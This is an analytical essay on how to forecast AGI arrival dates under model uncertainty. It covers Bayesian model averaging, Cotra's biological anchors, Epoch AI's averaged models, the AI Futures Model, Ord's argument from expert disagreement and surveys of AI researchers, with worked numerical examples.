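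Yudkowsky has been surprised in both directions. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that would go on to transcend human intelligence, which proved too early. Years later, AlphaGo and the early GPT models got further than he had expected with little engineering specific to each field of knowledge. He still tends to move his dates a little later because events usually run slower than he guesses, which suggests he doesn't think more efficient methods are enough to determine the timing.

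Overlooking a method that needs fewer resources makes a forecast too late, while overlooking an obstacle makes it too early, because AGI needs only one path to succeed but each path needs all of its steps. Suppose the listed path has a 50% chance of success by 2035. Adding an independent path with a 20% chance raises the total to 60%. If the listed path instead needs another step, which researchers have an 80% chance of completing in time, the original 50% falls to 40%. Forecasters should worry more about missing paths if they have estimated in detail the resources needed for one demanding route, and more about missing steps if they have extended a trend in benchmark scores to a threshold, since a system with a high score may still need further advances to do useful work.

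### When the best available model is implausible

A forecaster may have only one detailed model and not believe it. Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about what to do in that case. One defended Cotra's comparison with brains as a bad way to forecast AGI that was still better than the alternatives, and granted that the argument was somewhat crazy in absolute terms. The other asked whether it was then a mistake to let the argument change one's beliefs or plans very much.

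According to the critic, good arguments for an arrival date are more common if that date is right, but crazy ones turn up whatever the truth is, so finding a crazy one is weak evidence for its date. A forecaster who hasn't thought of most of the relevant hypotheses is relying on a jumble of guesses and analogies. Working out one unlikely hypothesis in detail makes it clearer but not more probable, so it should barely change the forecaster's overall distribution.

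The defender argued that most people know little, and that if someone's opinions are vague enough, the first argument with some basis in reality can justifiably change them a lot. They may have to act on that argument, because doing nothing is also a choice, but they shouldn't simply adopt the model's distribution or stop looking for other arguments. As an example, the defender pointed to Open Philanthropy, which between about 2016 and 2020 took a thin case for AGI within two decades seriously when nearly everyone thought it was far away. The defender thinks that decision looks very good in hindsight.

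The critic and the defender turned out to agree about the reasoning. The defender accepted the critic's conclusion for a model that is merely the most detailed one available, but thought Cotra's approach had a medium probability of being a generally good framework and considered it the most informative argument on the subject. That probability affects how far the model should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's vague opinions imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2040 and the model implies 60%. The forecast rises to 22% if the model has a 5% chance of being sound, and to 36% if it has a 40% chance.

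The critic is right that beating the other models doesn't justify giving a model any particular weight. But the defender's estimate can be tested, and the defender suggested how. The approach assumes that human technology lags behind nature by roughly the same margin in many fields, an assumption supported by one eight-page document. Researchers could compare more artefacts, fix the measurements in advance, and check whether the margin was equally uniform in 1950 or 2000.

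### When the doubt moves the median

The size of the reserve for the catch-all affects how far the median moves, but not in which direction. To find the direction, a forecaster can suppose that every hypothesis on the list is false and ask whether AGI would still probably arrive before their current median. If so, the reserve moves the median earlier. If AGI would probably come later or never, the median moves later, and if the chances are even, it stays where it is.

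The same test works for the ends of an 80% interval, with 10% in place of even odds. The interval widens in both directions if the catch-all puts more than 10% of its probability before the early end and more than 10% after the late end. In the example, the late end moved earlier because the faster paths put only about 7% after 2084. Soares similarly argues that error bars should be wide enough to include the kinds of surprises that tend to occur. Adding entropy just to be modest doesn't ensure that they are.

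Two forecasters who agree about unlisted paths may therefore need to move their medians in opposite directions. If both think AGI by an unlisted path is as likely to come before 2045 as after, the one with a median of 2032 should move it later and the one with a median of 2060 should move it earlier. Humbali's rule holds for everyone only if each forecaster expects unlisted paths to produce AGI later than their own median, however late that median is.

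## Averaging over several models

Forecasters who only partly trust a model can average its probabilities with those of a fallback distribution or of rival models, weighting each by how much they trust it. The hard parts are choosing the weights and noticing when several models share a mistake.

### One model that may be unsound

With a single model, the probability of AGI by year *y* is

P(AGI by y) = P(sound) × P(AGI by y | sound) + P(unsound) × P(AGI by y | unsound).

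The first conditional probability comes from the model and the second from the fallback distribution. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied this rule to scientific estimates of risk in *Probing the Improbable* (2010).

Suppose a forecaster has 70% trust in a model that gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. If their fallback estimate, the one they would use without the model, is 20%, the forecast is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, or 62%. If the fallback is 90%, the forecast is 83%. The same 30% doubt lowers the forecast by 18 points in the first case and raises it by 3 in the second. A forecaster with no fallback estimate can still say that the probability is between 56% and 86%, the results for fallbacks of 0% and 100%.

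Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg focused mainly on very small probabilities. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an accelerator will cause a disaster, and the calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw alone adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a thousand times the calculated figure.

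Doubt about an AGI model also tends to matter most in the tails. If the model gives a 0.1% chance of no AGI by 2060 and the fallback gives 30%, a forecaster who puts 70% weight on the model and 30% on the fallback should estimate about 9%. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's December 2025 adjustment moved the median for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half, but it moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

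### Letting the data set the weights

*Bayesian model averaging* extends the rule to any number of models. Each model's weight is its prior probability times its *marginal likelihood*, rescaled so that the weights sum to one:

P(M|D) ∝ P(M) × ∫ P(D|θ, M) P(θ|M) dθ

Here D is the data and θ is the model's parameters. The integral is the probability of the data under the model, averaged over all parameter values and weighted by their prior probability.

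Suppose one model gave an observed result a 30% chance. A more flexible model has three equally likely settings, which gave the result chances of 60%, 6% and 0%. Its best setting fits better than the first model, but its marginal likelihood is the average over all three settings, 22%. If the two models started with equal probability, the first now gets a weight of 58% and the flexible one 42%. Adding three more equally likely settings that gave the result no chance would cut the flexible model's weight to 27%, although its best setting fits as well as before. Modellers who widen their parameter ranges out of caution can therefore lower the weight of their own model.

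The average also shows how much of the spread comes from disagreement between models. If model *k* has weight *w*, mean date μₖ and variance σₖ², and μ is the overall mean, then

total variance = Σ w σₖ² + Σ w (μₖ − μ)².

The first sum is the spread within the models and the second is the spread between them. Suppose one model has a mean arrival date of 2032 and a standard deviation of 4 years, and another has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 10. With weights of 60% and 40%, the variance within the models is 50 and the variance between them is 78. The combined standard deviation is 11.3 years, more than either model reports. Sampling the first model's parameters more thoroughly would never reveal the larger part of this. (The formula requires both models to assume that AGI arrives eventually, since otherwise the variance isn't finite.)

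### When every model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the listed models is true. If none is, most of the weight still tends to go to whichever false model predicts least badly. In the earlier coin example, the observer considered only two possibilities, a 20% and an 80% chance of heads. After a fair coin landed heads 55 times in 100 tosses, the observer was almost certain of 80%, so the averaged forecast of heads on the next toss was also about 80%.

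*Stacking* weights the models so that their combination best predicts observations held back from the fit. For this coin, it gives 58% of the weight to the 80% hypothesis and 42% to the other, which puts the combined probability of heads at 55%. Both hypotheses are false, but combining them helps because they err in opposite directions. If the observer had considered only 70% and 80%, no weighting could have brought the prediction below 70%.

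Stacking is difficult here because, like tuning a power on the likelihood, it needs many scored predictions. A model that predicts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about which score amounts to AGI. Bayesian averaging has a related problem, since models that agree about the past have similar marginal likelihoods even if their forecasts differ. AGI forecasters mostly set the weights by hand.

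### Biological anchors as a weighted mixture

Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known forecast with hand-set weights. Cotra first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, then when somebody could afford that much. The first estimate uses six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". The table gives the typical requirement under each anchor, from Epoch AI's summary, and the anchor's weight, from Astral Codex Ten.

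| Anchor | Assumption about training | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 15% |
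| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Every anchor is much too low | | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, though both versions give the three horizons combined 65%. In any case, Cotra warned when announcing the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were still very much in flux.

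Forecasters have to use judgement in setting each anchor as well as in weighting it. Astral Codex Ten calculates that a brain performs only about 10²⁴ operations while growing up, hardly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If that were enough for human-level AI, a lab would probably have built it by accident. Cotra therefore raised the lifetime estimate and gave it little weight. Each of the three horizons covers a thousandfold range of feedback times, and Cotra spread the probability evenly on a log scale within each range. She said the largest source of uncertainty was which horizon is appropriate.

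For the second question, Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years and the price of computation about every two and a half years. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The resulting mixture produced the forecast given earlier, with a median of 2052.

The last 10% of the weight is a catch-all, but it covers only the possibility that the anchors are too low, so it pushes the forecast later. If it contributes nothing before 2050, removing it and rescaling the rest would raise the chance by 2050 from 47% to 52%. Reserving it instead for methods that need little compute and would all succeed by then would give 57%. Cotra did treat each anchor as also covering unknown methods of roughly the same difficulty, so the report depended less on particular methods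 than the table suggests.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found it suspicious that estimates so far apart produced such similar dates. Four of the six anchors pointed to within twenty years of 2050. Much of this agreement comes from the growth rates, which all the anchors share. While all three trends last, they make a training run ten times more affordable about every two and a half years, so a thousandfold disagreement between anchors becomes a gap of only about eight years. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence for 2050. If growth turned out slower than Cotra assumed, every date would move later.

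Alexander also changed the weights, growth rates and spending limit, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This test is weaker than it looks because some of the changes favoured earlier dates and others later ones. The new weights summed to 100%, leaving nothing for the catch-all.

### Epoch AI's average of five models

In 2023 Epoch AI averaged biological anchors with four other models. Eight staff members judged how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. Epoch scaled each person's answers to total 100% and took the mean.

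| Model | Basis | Weight | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation in brains and evolution | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | Davidson's rule for a run of failures | 28% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | Gaps between past accelerations of economic growth | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights | Share of the necessary discoveries already made | 3% | 8% | 15% |
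| Whole brain emulation | When someone could scan and simulate a human brain | 3% | 25% | 88% |
| Weighted average | | | 27% | 54% |

Epoch fitted smooth curves to the models before averaging, so the last row differs by a few points from a direct average of the others. The mixture reached 10% probability in 2032, 50% in 2089 and 90% in 3022. Half the weight was on a model with a median of 2052, but the mixture's median was 37 years later because most of the other models put so much probability beyond this century. The 10% date hardly changed, since biological anchors alone had reached 10% in 2031.

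The result depended heavily on the weights. One staff member gave biological anchors 83% of the weight and another gave them 14%. Using their weights in the table gives a 41% and a 16% chance of arrival by 2050, respectively. Epoch warned that the result was even more sensitive to the aggregation method, and that the models didn't all forecast the same event. The emulation model, for example, forecasts the arrival of a technology that AGI may not need.

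Epoch justified the average with the same decomposition as before, multiplying the probability of each model's assumptions by the forecast given those assumptions and adding the results. This requires exactly one set of assumptions to be true. Scaling the weights to 100% removes any probability that all five models are wrong, so a reader who thinks they might be has to add it back. For example, someone who sees a 40% chance that all five are wrong, and would give AGI a 60% chance by 2050 in that case, should raise the 27% to 40%.

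### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on a trend in what AI systems can do, rather than on a comparison with brains. Its December 2025 model has three stages. The first extrapolates METR's time horizon to the task length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need to handle, and adjusts the trend for slower growth in computing and labour, for AI's own contribution to research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. The second stage tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until an AI matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence or run into limits.

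The forecasters then combined the model with their own judgement. Kokotajlo felt intuitively that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but mostly deferred to the model and gave that intuition some weight. Kokotajlo didn't trust the model very much, but knew of no single method that deserved more trust. The resulting forecast is in effect a mixture of the model and intuition, with unstated weights.

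A forecaster who relies on a single model can learn less from a surprise. If something happens that had a low probability under the model, Bayes' rule can reweight the parameters but can't identify a better structure. If the forecaster had combined the model with a rival in a formal mixture, the same surprise would also shift weight between the models.

### The shape of the curve

An earlier model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, shows how an assumption about a curve's shape can matter more than the measurements fed into it. A computational physicist worked through the code and criticised one of its two main growth curves. On that curve the first doubling of the time horizon took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

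4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years no matter how low it starts.

The next table shows how long two curves take to reach a horizon of ten working years, the threshold Lifland used for a superhuman coder. These times exclude any speed-up from AI helping with research. The first starting point is 15 minutes, the model's estimate for early 2025, and the second is 60 billion times shorter.

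| Curve | From 15 minutes | From 15 billionths of a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 6.1 years | 19.5 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |

On the accelerating curve, an absurd starting value delays the forecast date by about eight months, while choosing the other curve delays it by three years even with the correct starting value. When someone put the absurd value into the full simulation, the most probable date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

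The forecasters had given about 40% to each of the two curves, so they allowed for doubt about shape. But they fixed the 10% figure while randomly sampling many parameters that mattered less. The physicist also found that two three-parameter curves fitted METR's eleven data points almost equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The result therefore depended on the reasons for preferring one shape, which the physicist thought were weak.

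When run backwards, the model also implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by far more than the 3–30% that one of the forecasters had estimated. The AI Futures Project corrected several mistakes, paid the physicist $500 and let the 10% figure vary, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. It also asked what better model people should use. Anyone who has to act on a forecast can fairly ask that, but the lack of a better model doesn't make this one more likely to be right.

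The newer AI Futures Model has a similar sensitivity. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the parameter for whether doublings get easier can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, thought the time horizon too poorly defined to settle that parameter, and built a model without it. Kwa's version has 8 parameters instead of 33. Its main equation gives the growth of software efficiency, S:

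S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining tasks, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labour on each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as C × S grows, so better software leads to more automation, which improves software further.

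In Kwa's model, the median date for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. Kwa made several assumptions that favour later dates, including that automation never reaches 100%, and concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. Much of the model uncertainty lies in those two exceptions. The model takes the growth of computing and labour as given, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how likely a stall is and have to estimate that probability separately.

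### Averaging versions of a bad method

Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors applies to any average of this kind. He extends his IQ comparison by imagining five ways of guessing the IQ of the smartest people and three ways of guessing the IQ needed to destroy the world. He says that putting wide intervals around the guesses and mixing the distributions still leaves "a load of nonsense". He adds that a long report full of alternative calculations probably makes readers trust the method more, when the uncertainty should have led the report's author to abandon the method.

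The logic is sound if the method really contains no information. If a set of calculations would have given the same results whether AGI was five years away or a hundred, so would any weighted average of them. But averaging can work very well when the components do contain information. Yudkowsky himself mentions that the leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings for Netflix averaged 107 models to reduce noise. The contestants could score their models against real ratings, which nobody can yet do for a set of AGI models, so the dispute depends on whether computing power provides any information about the date.

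In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, responds to the comparison with a brain's 20 watts by listing conditions that would make power use worth studying. For example, AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, insect-like abilities would have to appear at around insect-level power use, and there would have to be no better measure available. He thinks computing power meets conditions like these and electrical power doesn't. If so, biological anchors, which use computing power, deserve some weight, though the conditions don't determine how much.

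Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, also argued that Yudkowsky had misread the report's purpose. The report estimates when one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, and somebody may find a cheaper route first, so its dates are a "soft upper bound". Karnofsky had made the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Yudkowsky answered in the dialogue that the bound fails if the expensive route wouldn't work at all, which he thought probable. Karnofsky thought something close to that route probably would work, given decades of further research.

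If Karnofsky is right, averaging may be the wrong way to use the report. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance by 2052 for unrelated reasons, and learns that one expensive route has a 50% chance of becoming affordable by then. Averaging the two figures equally would lower the forecast to 60%, even though the second figure is no reason to lower it. Karnofsky acknowledged that the report gives people with unrelated reasons for expecting AGI soon no positive argument to change their minds. An average is more appropriate if the distribution is a central estimate. Cotra preferred that reading because she thought other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable data, roughly offset the chance of a cheaper route.

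Averaging over models can be justified even if none of them is good. A forecaster who discards a model still needs a distribution from somewhere, as the Open Philanthropy characters say in the dialogue. Yudkowsky accepts this and would use intuitive probabilities, without expecting them to be very accurate. The choice is then between giving the model no weight and giving it a little, and the difference may be small. If intuition gives AGI a 60% chance by 2040 and the anchors give 30%, a 10% weight on the anchors lowers the forecast to 57%. The choice matters much more to someone with no strong view, who may take most of their forecast from the report.

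### Models that fail together

Agreement between two models should increase a forecaster's confidence only if one could fail without the other. Suppose each model gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035 and has a 70% chance of being sound, and the forecaster would fall back on 20% if no model were sound. With one model, the forecast is 48%. If the two fail independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one is sound, and the forecast rises to 56%. If they share all their flaws, the forecast stays at 48%.

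Published AGI models are less independent than their number suggests. When critics attacked the time-horizon model in *AI 2027*, the modellers pointed to a second model that they preferred. But the second model used the time-horizon calculation for about 18 of the 42 months in its central path, so a mistake in the curve would have affected both. Kwa's simpler model gives a date in 2032, and the December 2025 AI Futures Model had coding automated in the early 2030s. METR rightly takes this as a sign that the larger model's conclusions survive simplification. But Kwa derived the simpler model from the larger one and took many parameter ranges from existing timelines models. Their agreement tests whether the extra detail matters, but both could still be wrong about how automation speeds up research.

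Shared assumptions also distort the weights. Suppose a forecaster averages four models equally. Three are versions of one approach, and each gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, while the fourth gives 20%, so the average is 57.5%. Giving each approach half the weight, and splitting the first half among its three versions, lowers the average to 45%. It also prevents a modeller from raising the forecast just by publishing another version of the first approach.

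The same evidence can also enter one model twice. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, but in 2024 and 2025 it doubled roughly twice as fast. One critic of *AI 2027* argued that the modellers used this acceleration to justify a curve with ever-shorter doubling times, then added a separate speed-up from AI's help with research, which could have explained the acceleration by itself. The modellers replied that these were different processes and both belonged in the model. Both may be real, but if each is set large enough to explain the whole acceleration, the model will predict more acceleration than was observed.

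When several models share an assumption, a forecaster can apply the sound-or-unsound rule to that assumption before averaging the models. Suppose the models average to a 65% chance of AGI by 2035, and all of them assume that spending on computing keeps growing until 2030. If the forecaster gives that assumption an 80% chance of being true, and would put AGI by 2035 at 25% without it, the forecast is 57%. Adding more models that share the assumption can change the 65%, but not the 80% or the 25%.

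## Disagreement among forecasters and imprecise probabilities

After averaging every available model, a forecaster still has to decide how to respond to people who know the same models but expect different dates. In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that this disagreement is itself a reason for a broad distribution. Unlike Humbali, he doesn't claim that doubt should always make the median later.

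### Ord's argument from disagreement

The argument has three premises:

1. Very capable, well-informed people disagree about when AI will transform the world, and they have gone on disagreeing while all of them updated on the evidence.
2. Anyone with a narrow distribution has to think there is very little chance that some of these people see the matter more clearly. Among equals, that happens half the time.
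3. Many of these people hold broad distributions themselves.

For the first premise, Ord cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps have moved their forecasts earlier. Before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant ten to twenty years, which many people would now call long.

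Ord adds to the second premise that the dissenters come from different fields and rely on rules of thumb that no single person is in a good position to judge. For the third, he compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks mixing the three would be a reasonable choice for a forecaster.

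He himself forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. These figures imply an average hazard of about 3.5% a year for the first three years, about 6% from then until 2038, and under 2% for the rest of the interval.

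Ord kept the same median in a July interview. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists fourteen mistakes that Ord sees people make, including dismissing dissenting experts and using the same word for very different events. Ord thought the best short answer to when AGI will arrive was "We don't know". He couldn't rule out that it would arrive in nine months, or even that it had already arrived in secret, though he thought that unlikely.

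In the interview, Ord also gives his reasons for the 2038 date. He argues that nobody knows how many more benchmarks AI will have to master, that companies can't keep increasing their spending on computing at the same rate, and that the recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. If scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s, he suspects that AGI may need new ideas, which fits the drop in his hazard rate after 2038. These reasons are claims about AI, whereas the argument from disagreement supports only the width of his distribution. Acting on that argument would move Kokotajlo's median later and Erdil's earlier.

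### What disagreement is evidence of

Disagreement about AGI dates is weak evidence about which date is correct, because clever people would probably disagree whether or not the forecasters who expect AGI soon were right. It is better evidence about how reliable such forecasts are. If two equally good forecasters choose 2027 and 2045, at least one is wrong by nine years or more. If their errors are independent, the 18-year gap suggests that each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of about 18/√2, or 13 years. One pair is a tiny sample, but it should make anyone whose interval is three years wide worry that it is too narrow.

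This estimate leaves out any error the two forecasters share. Ord reproduces a graph showing that the average Metaculus forecast of the wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Either the old forecasts were much too late or the new ones are much too early, and averaging more users' forecasts would not have helped in either case.

Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different things, so some of the gap between their forecasts isn't error. One reader of the essay objected that Ord's own examples of a transformative threshold have the same problem. AI that could take over the world, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable and AI that doubles the rate of progress could arrive at quite different times, and each is vague. Ord agreed, but replied that a crisp threshold can draw attention to the wrong thing, such as whether the last 1% of remote jobs will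 always go to humans for legal reasons. That is a fair defence for someone planning a career, but with a vague threshold, part of the width of his distribution comes from doubt about what counts as transformative, and learning more about AI won't remove that doubt.

Another reader accepted the case for a broad distribution and put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Deferring to other experts made this reader's distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but it also raised the probability of very early dates. The reader didn't think these changes mattered much.

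This reader usually publishes figures close to those they held before deferring to anyone, to avoid a "deference cascade". Suppose one person has evidence for 2030 and nine others adopt that date out of respect. An eleventh person who sees ten matching forecasts has only one person's evidence. Double counting also creates some tension between Ord's second and third premises. If the published distributions are broad because the forecasters already allowed for dissent, someone who mixes them and then widens the result counts that dissent twice.

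### Which people to move towards

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Humbali eventually appeals to respectable opinion. A forecaster who does the same has to decide whose opinions to move towards and why, and that choice can change the forecast AGI arrival date by decades.

The latest large survey of AI researchers is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts ran it in December 2024 and emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' combined estimate gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Earlier surveys gave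 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

The much smaller *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who were due to attend a 2026 summit on existential security and agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

Two other groups' medians fall on either side of these. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, which also gives the panel's definition of AGI. Respondents to a 2025 survey on AI progress had a median of 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

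| Group | Survey date | Threshold | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the AI progress survey | 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 |
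| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The difference in thresholds doesn't explain why the panel's date is eight years later than the researchers'. The panel's threshold leaves out physical work and a tenth of the rest, so it looks easier to meet than "every task".

How people come to be in each group also affects its forecasts. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, warns that surveys of researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. Both effects would make the dates too early. But Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish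 less than they used to at the venues it sampled. If those people expect AGI sooner than academics do, the survey's date is too late.

A better reason to favour some people is that they have forecast AI well. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is reason to suspect that the panel's date of 2050 is too late. Track records help less in choosing between individuals, because Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* that people with short and long timelines did about equally well on questions about 2025.

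### Reading the spread in a survey

The middle half of the safety leaders gave medians between about 2032 and 2037. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of the medians for full automation ranged from about 2045 to after 2120. One reader of the two surveys attributed the difference to the threshold, which had been relaxed from all tasks to about 90% of them. Another thought it mattered more that the surveys had asked different people.

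Neither range shows how uncertain each respondent is. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. If a hundred respondents all shared Kokotajlo's distribution, they would give the same median even though each of them was very uncertain. To get a distribution over dates from a survey, a forecaster has to ask respondents for their whole distributions, not just their medians, and combine them.

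Question wording can matter more than the choice of respondents. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation that way too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the researchers put it at 2098, 56 years after their date of 2042 for tasks. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, so the gap isn't a quirk of one sample. According to Portfolio, the survey team isn't sure why it is so large, though differences in definitions and wording probably contribute. A forecaster who wants to defer to AI researchers still has to choose which date to use.

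### Two forecasters, three ways to combine them

Suppose two forecasters are both sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2051, but one expects it early in that period and the other late.

| Forecast | 2027–2031 | 2032–2036 | 2037–2041 | 2042–2046 | 2047–2051 | AGI by end of 2036 | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 25% | 50% | 20% | 4% | 1% | 75% | 12 years |
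| Late forecaster | 1% | 4% | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 12 years |
| Linear average | 13% | 27% | 20% | 27% | 13% | 40% | 17 years |
| Logarithmic average | 9% | 24% | 34% | 24% | 9% | 33% | 14 years |
| Independent evidence | 3% | 24% | 47% | 24% | 3% | 26% | 12 years |

The *linear average* adds the two probabilities for each period and halves the sum. It keeps both peaks, with a dip between them, and is wider than either original. It suits a forecaster who thinks one of the two has the right picture of AI but doesn't know which. Ord's second premise describes that situation, and the mixture he suggests is a linear average.

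The *logarithmic average* multiplies the two probabilities for each period, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to one:

p(t) ∝ √(p₁(t) × p₂(t))

The logarithmic average has a single peak in 2037–2041, the only period that both forecasters took fairly seriously. This is a better compromise if each has part of the truth, but a forecaster who nearly rules something out has a large effect on the result. If one forecaster gives a 0.01% chance that AGI arrives after 2050 and the other gives 60%, the linear average is 30% and the logarithmic average is 1.2%. A forecaster who writes 0.01% may only mean "very unlikely", so it is worth checking what they meant before using this method.

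The two averages also behave differently as time passes. If 2031 ends without AGI, the late forecaster, who gave that outcome 99%, has done better than the early one, who gave it 75%. Updating the linear average by Bayes' rule therefore raises the late forecaster's weight from 50% to 57%, and gives AGI a 31% chance of arriving in 2032–2036. Updating each forecaster separately and then averaging them with equal weights gives 35%, because it ignores how well each one predicted the first five years. The logarithmic average gives the same result whether the updating happens before or after the averaging.

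The last row treats each forecast as evidence. If both people began with the same prior, dividing a person's forecast by that prior recovers the strength of that person's evidence, and the combined forecast is

p(t) ∝ prior(t) × [p₁(t)/prior(t)] × [p₂(t)/prior(t)].

The row assumes an even prior over the five periods and that the two forecasters have completely separate evidence. It gives 47% to 2037–2041, although neither forecaster gave that period more than 20%, because the early forecaster's evidence counts against the late periods and the late forecaster's counts against the early ones, which leaves the middle. If the two bodies of evidence overlap so much that together they are worth only as much as one, halving the strength of each gives exactly the logarithmic average.

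### Agreement and shared evidence

The same question arises when forecasters agree. Suppose two people each give AGI a 70% chance by 2035. Both averages give 70%. But if the two started from a shared prior of 50% and found separate evidence, each person's evidence favours arrival by 2035 by 7 to 3. Their combined evidence favours it by 49 to 9, so the combined forecast should be 84%. If they read the same evidence, it should stay at 70%. If the shared prior was 80%, each found evidence against arrival by 2035, and separate evidence would bring the forecast down to 58%. To combine forecasts properly, we need to know the forecasters' priors and what evidence they used, but published AGI forecasts rarely include either.

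Recent warnings about AI probably overlap a great deal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) quoted several well-known people who had become much more alarmed. Kokotajlo now expected that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027. The magazine described the people who focus on these risks as a small world, and named METR's report on the pace of AI progress at Anthropic as the most influential new evidence. Anthropic had redacted the report's most important data.

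A sceptic about intelligence explosions thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and shares the alarm, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Someone who has already updated on the report should give little extra weight to each new person who finds it alarming. Ord's median of 2038 predates the report's release, so it doesn't reflect disagreement with it.

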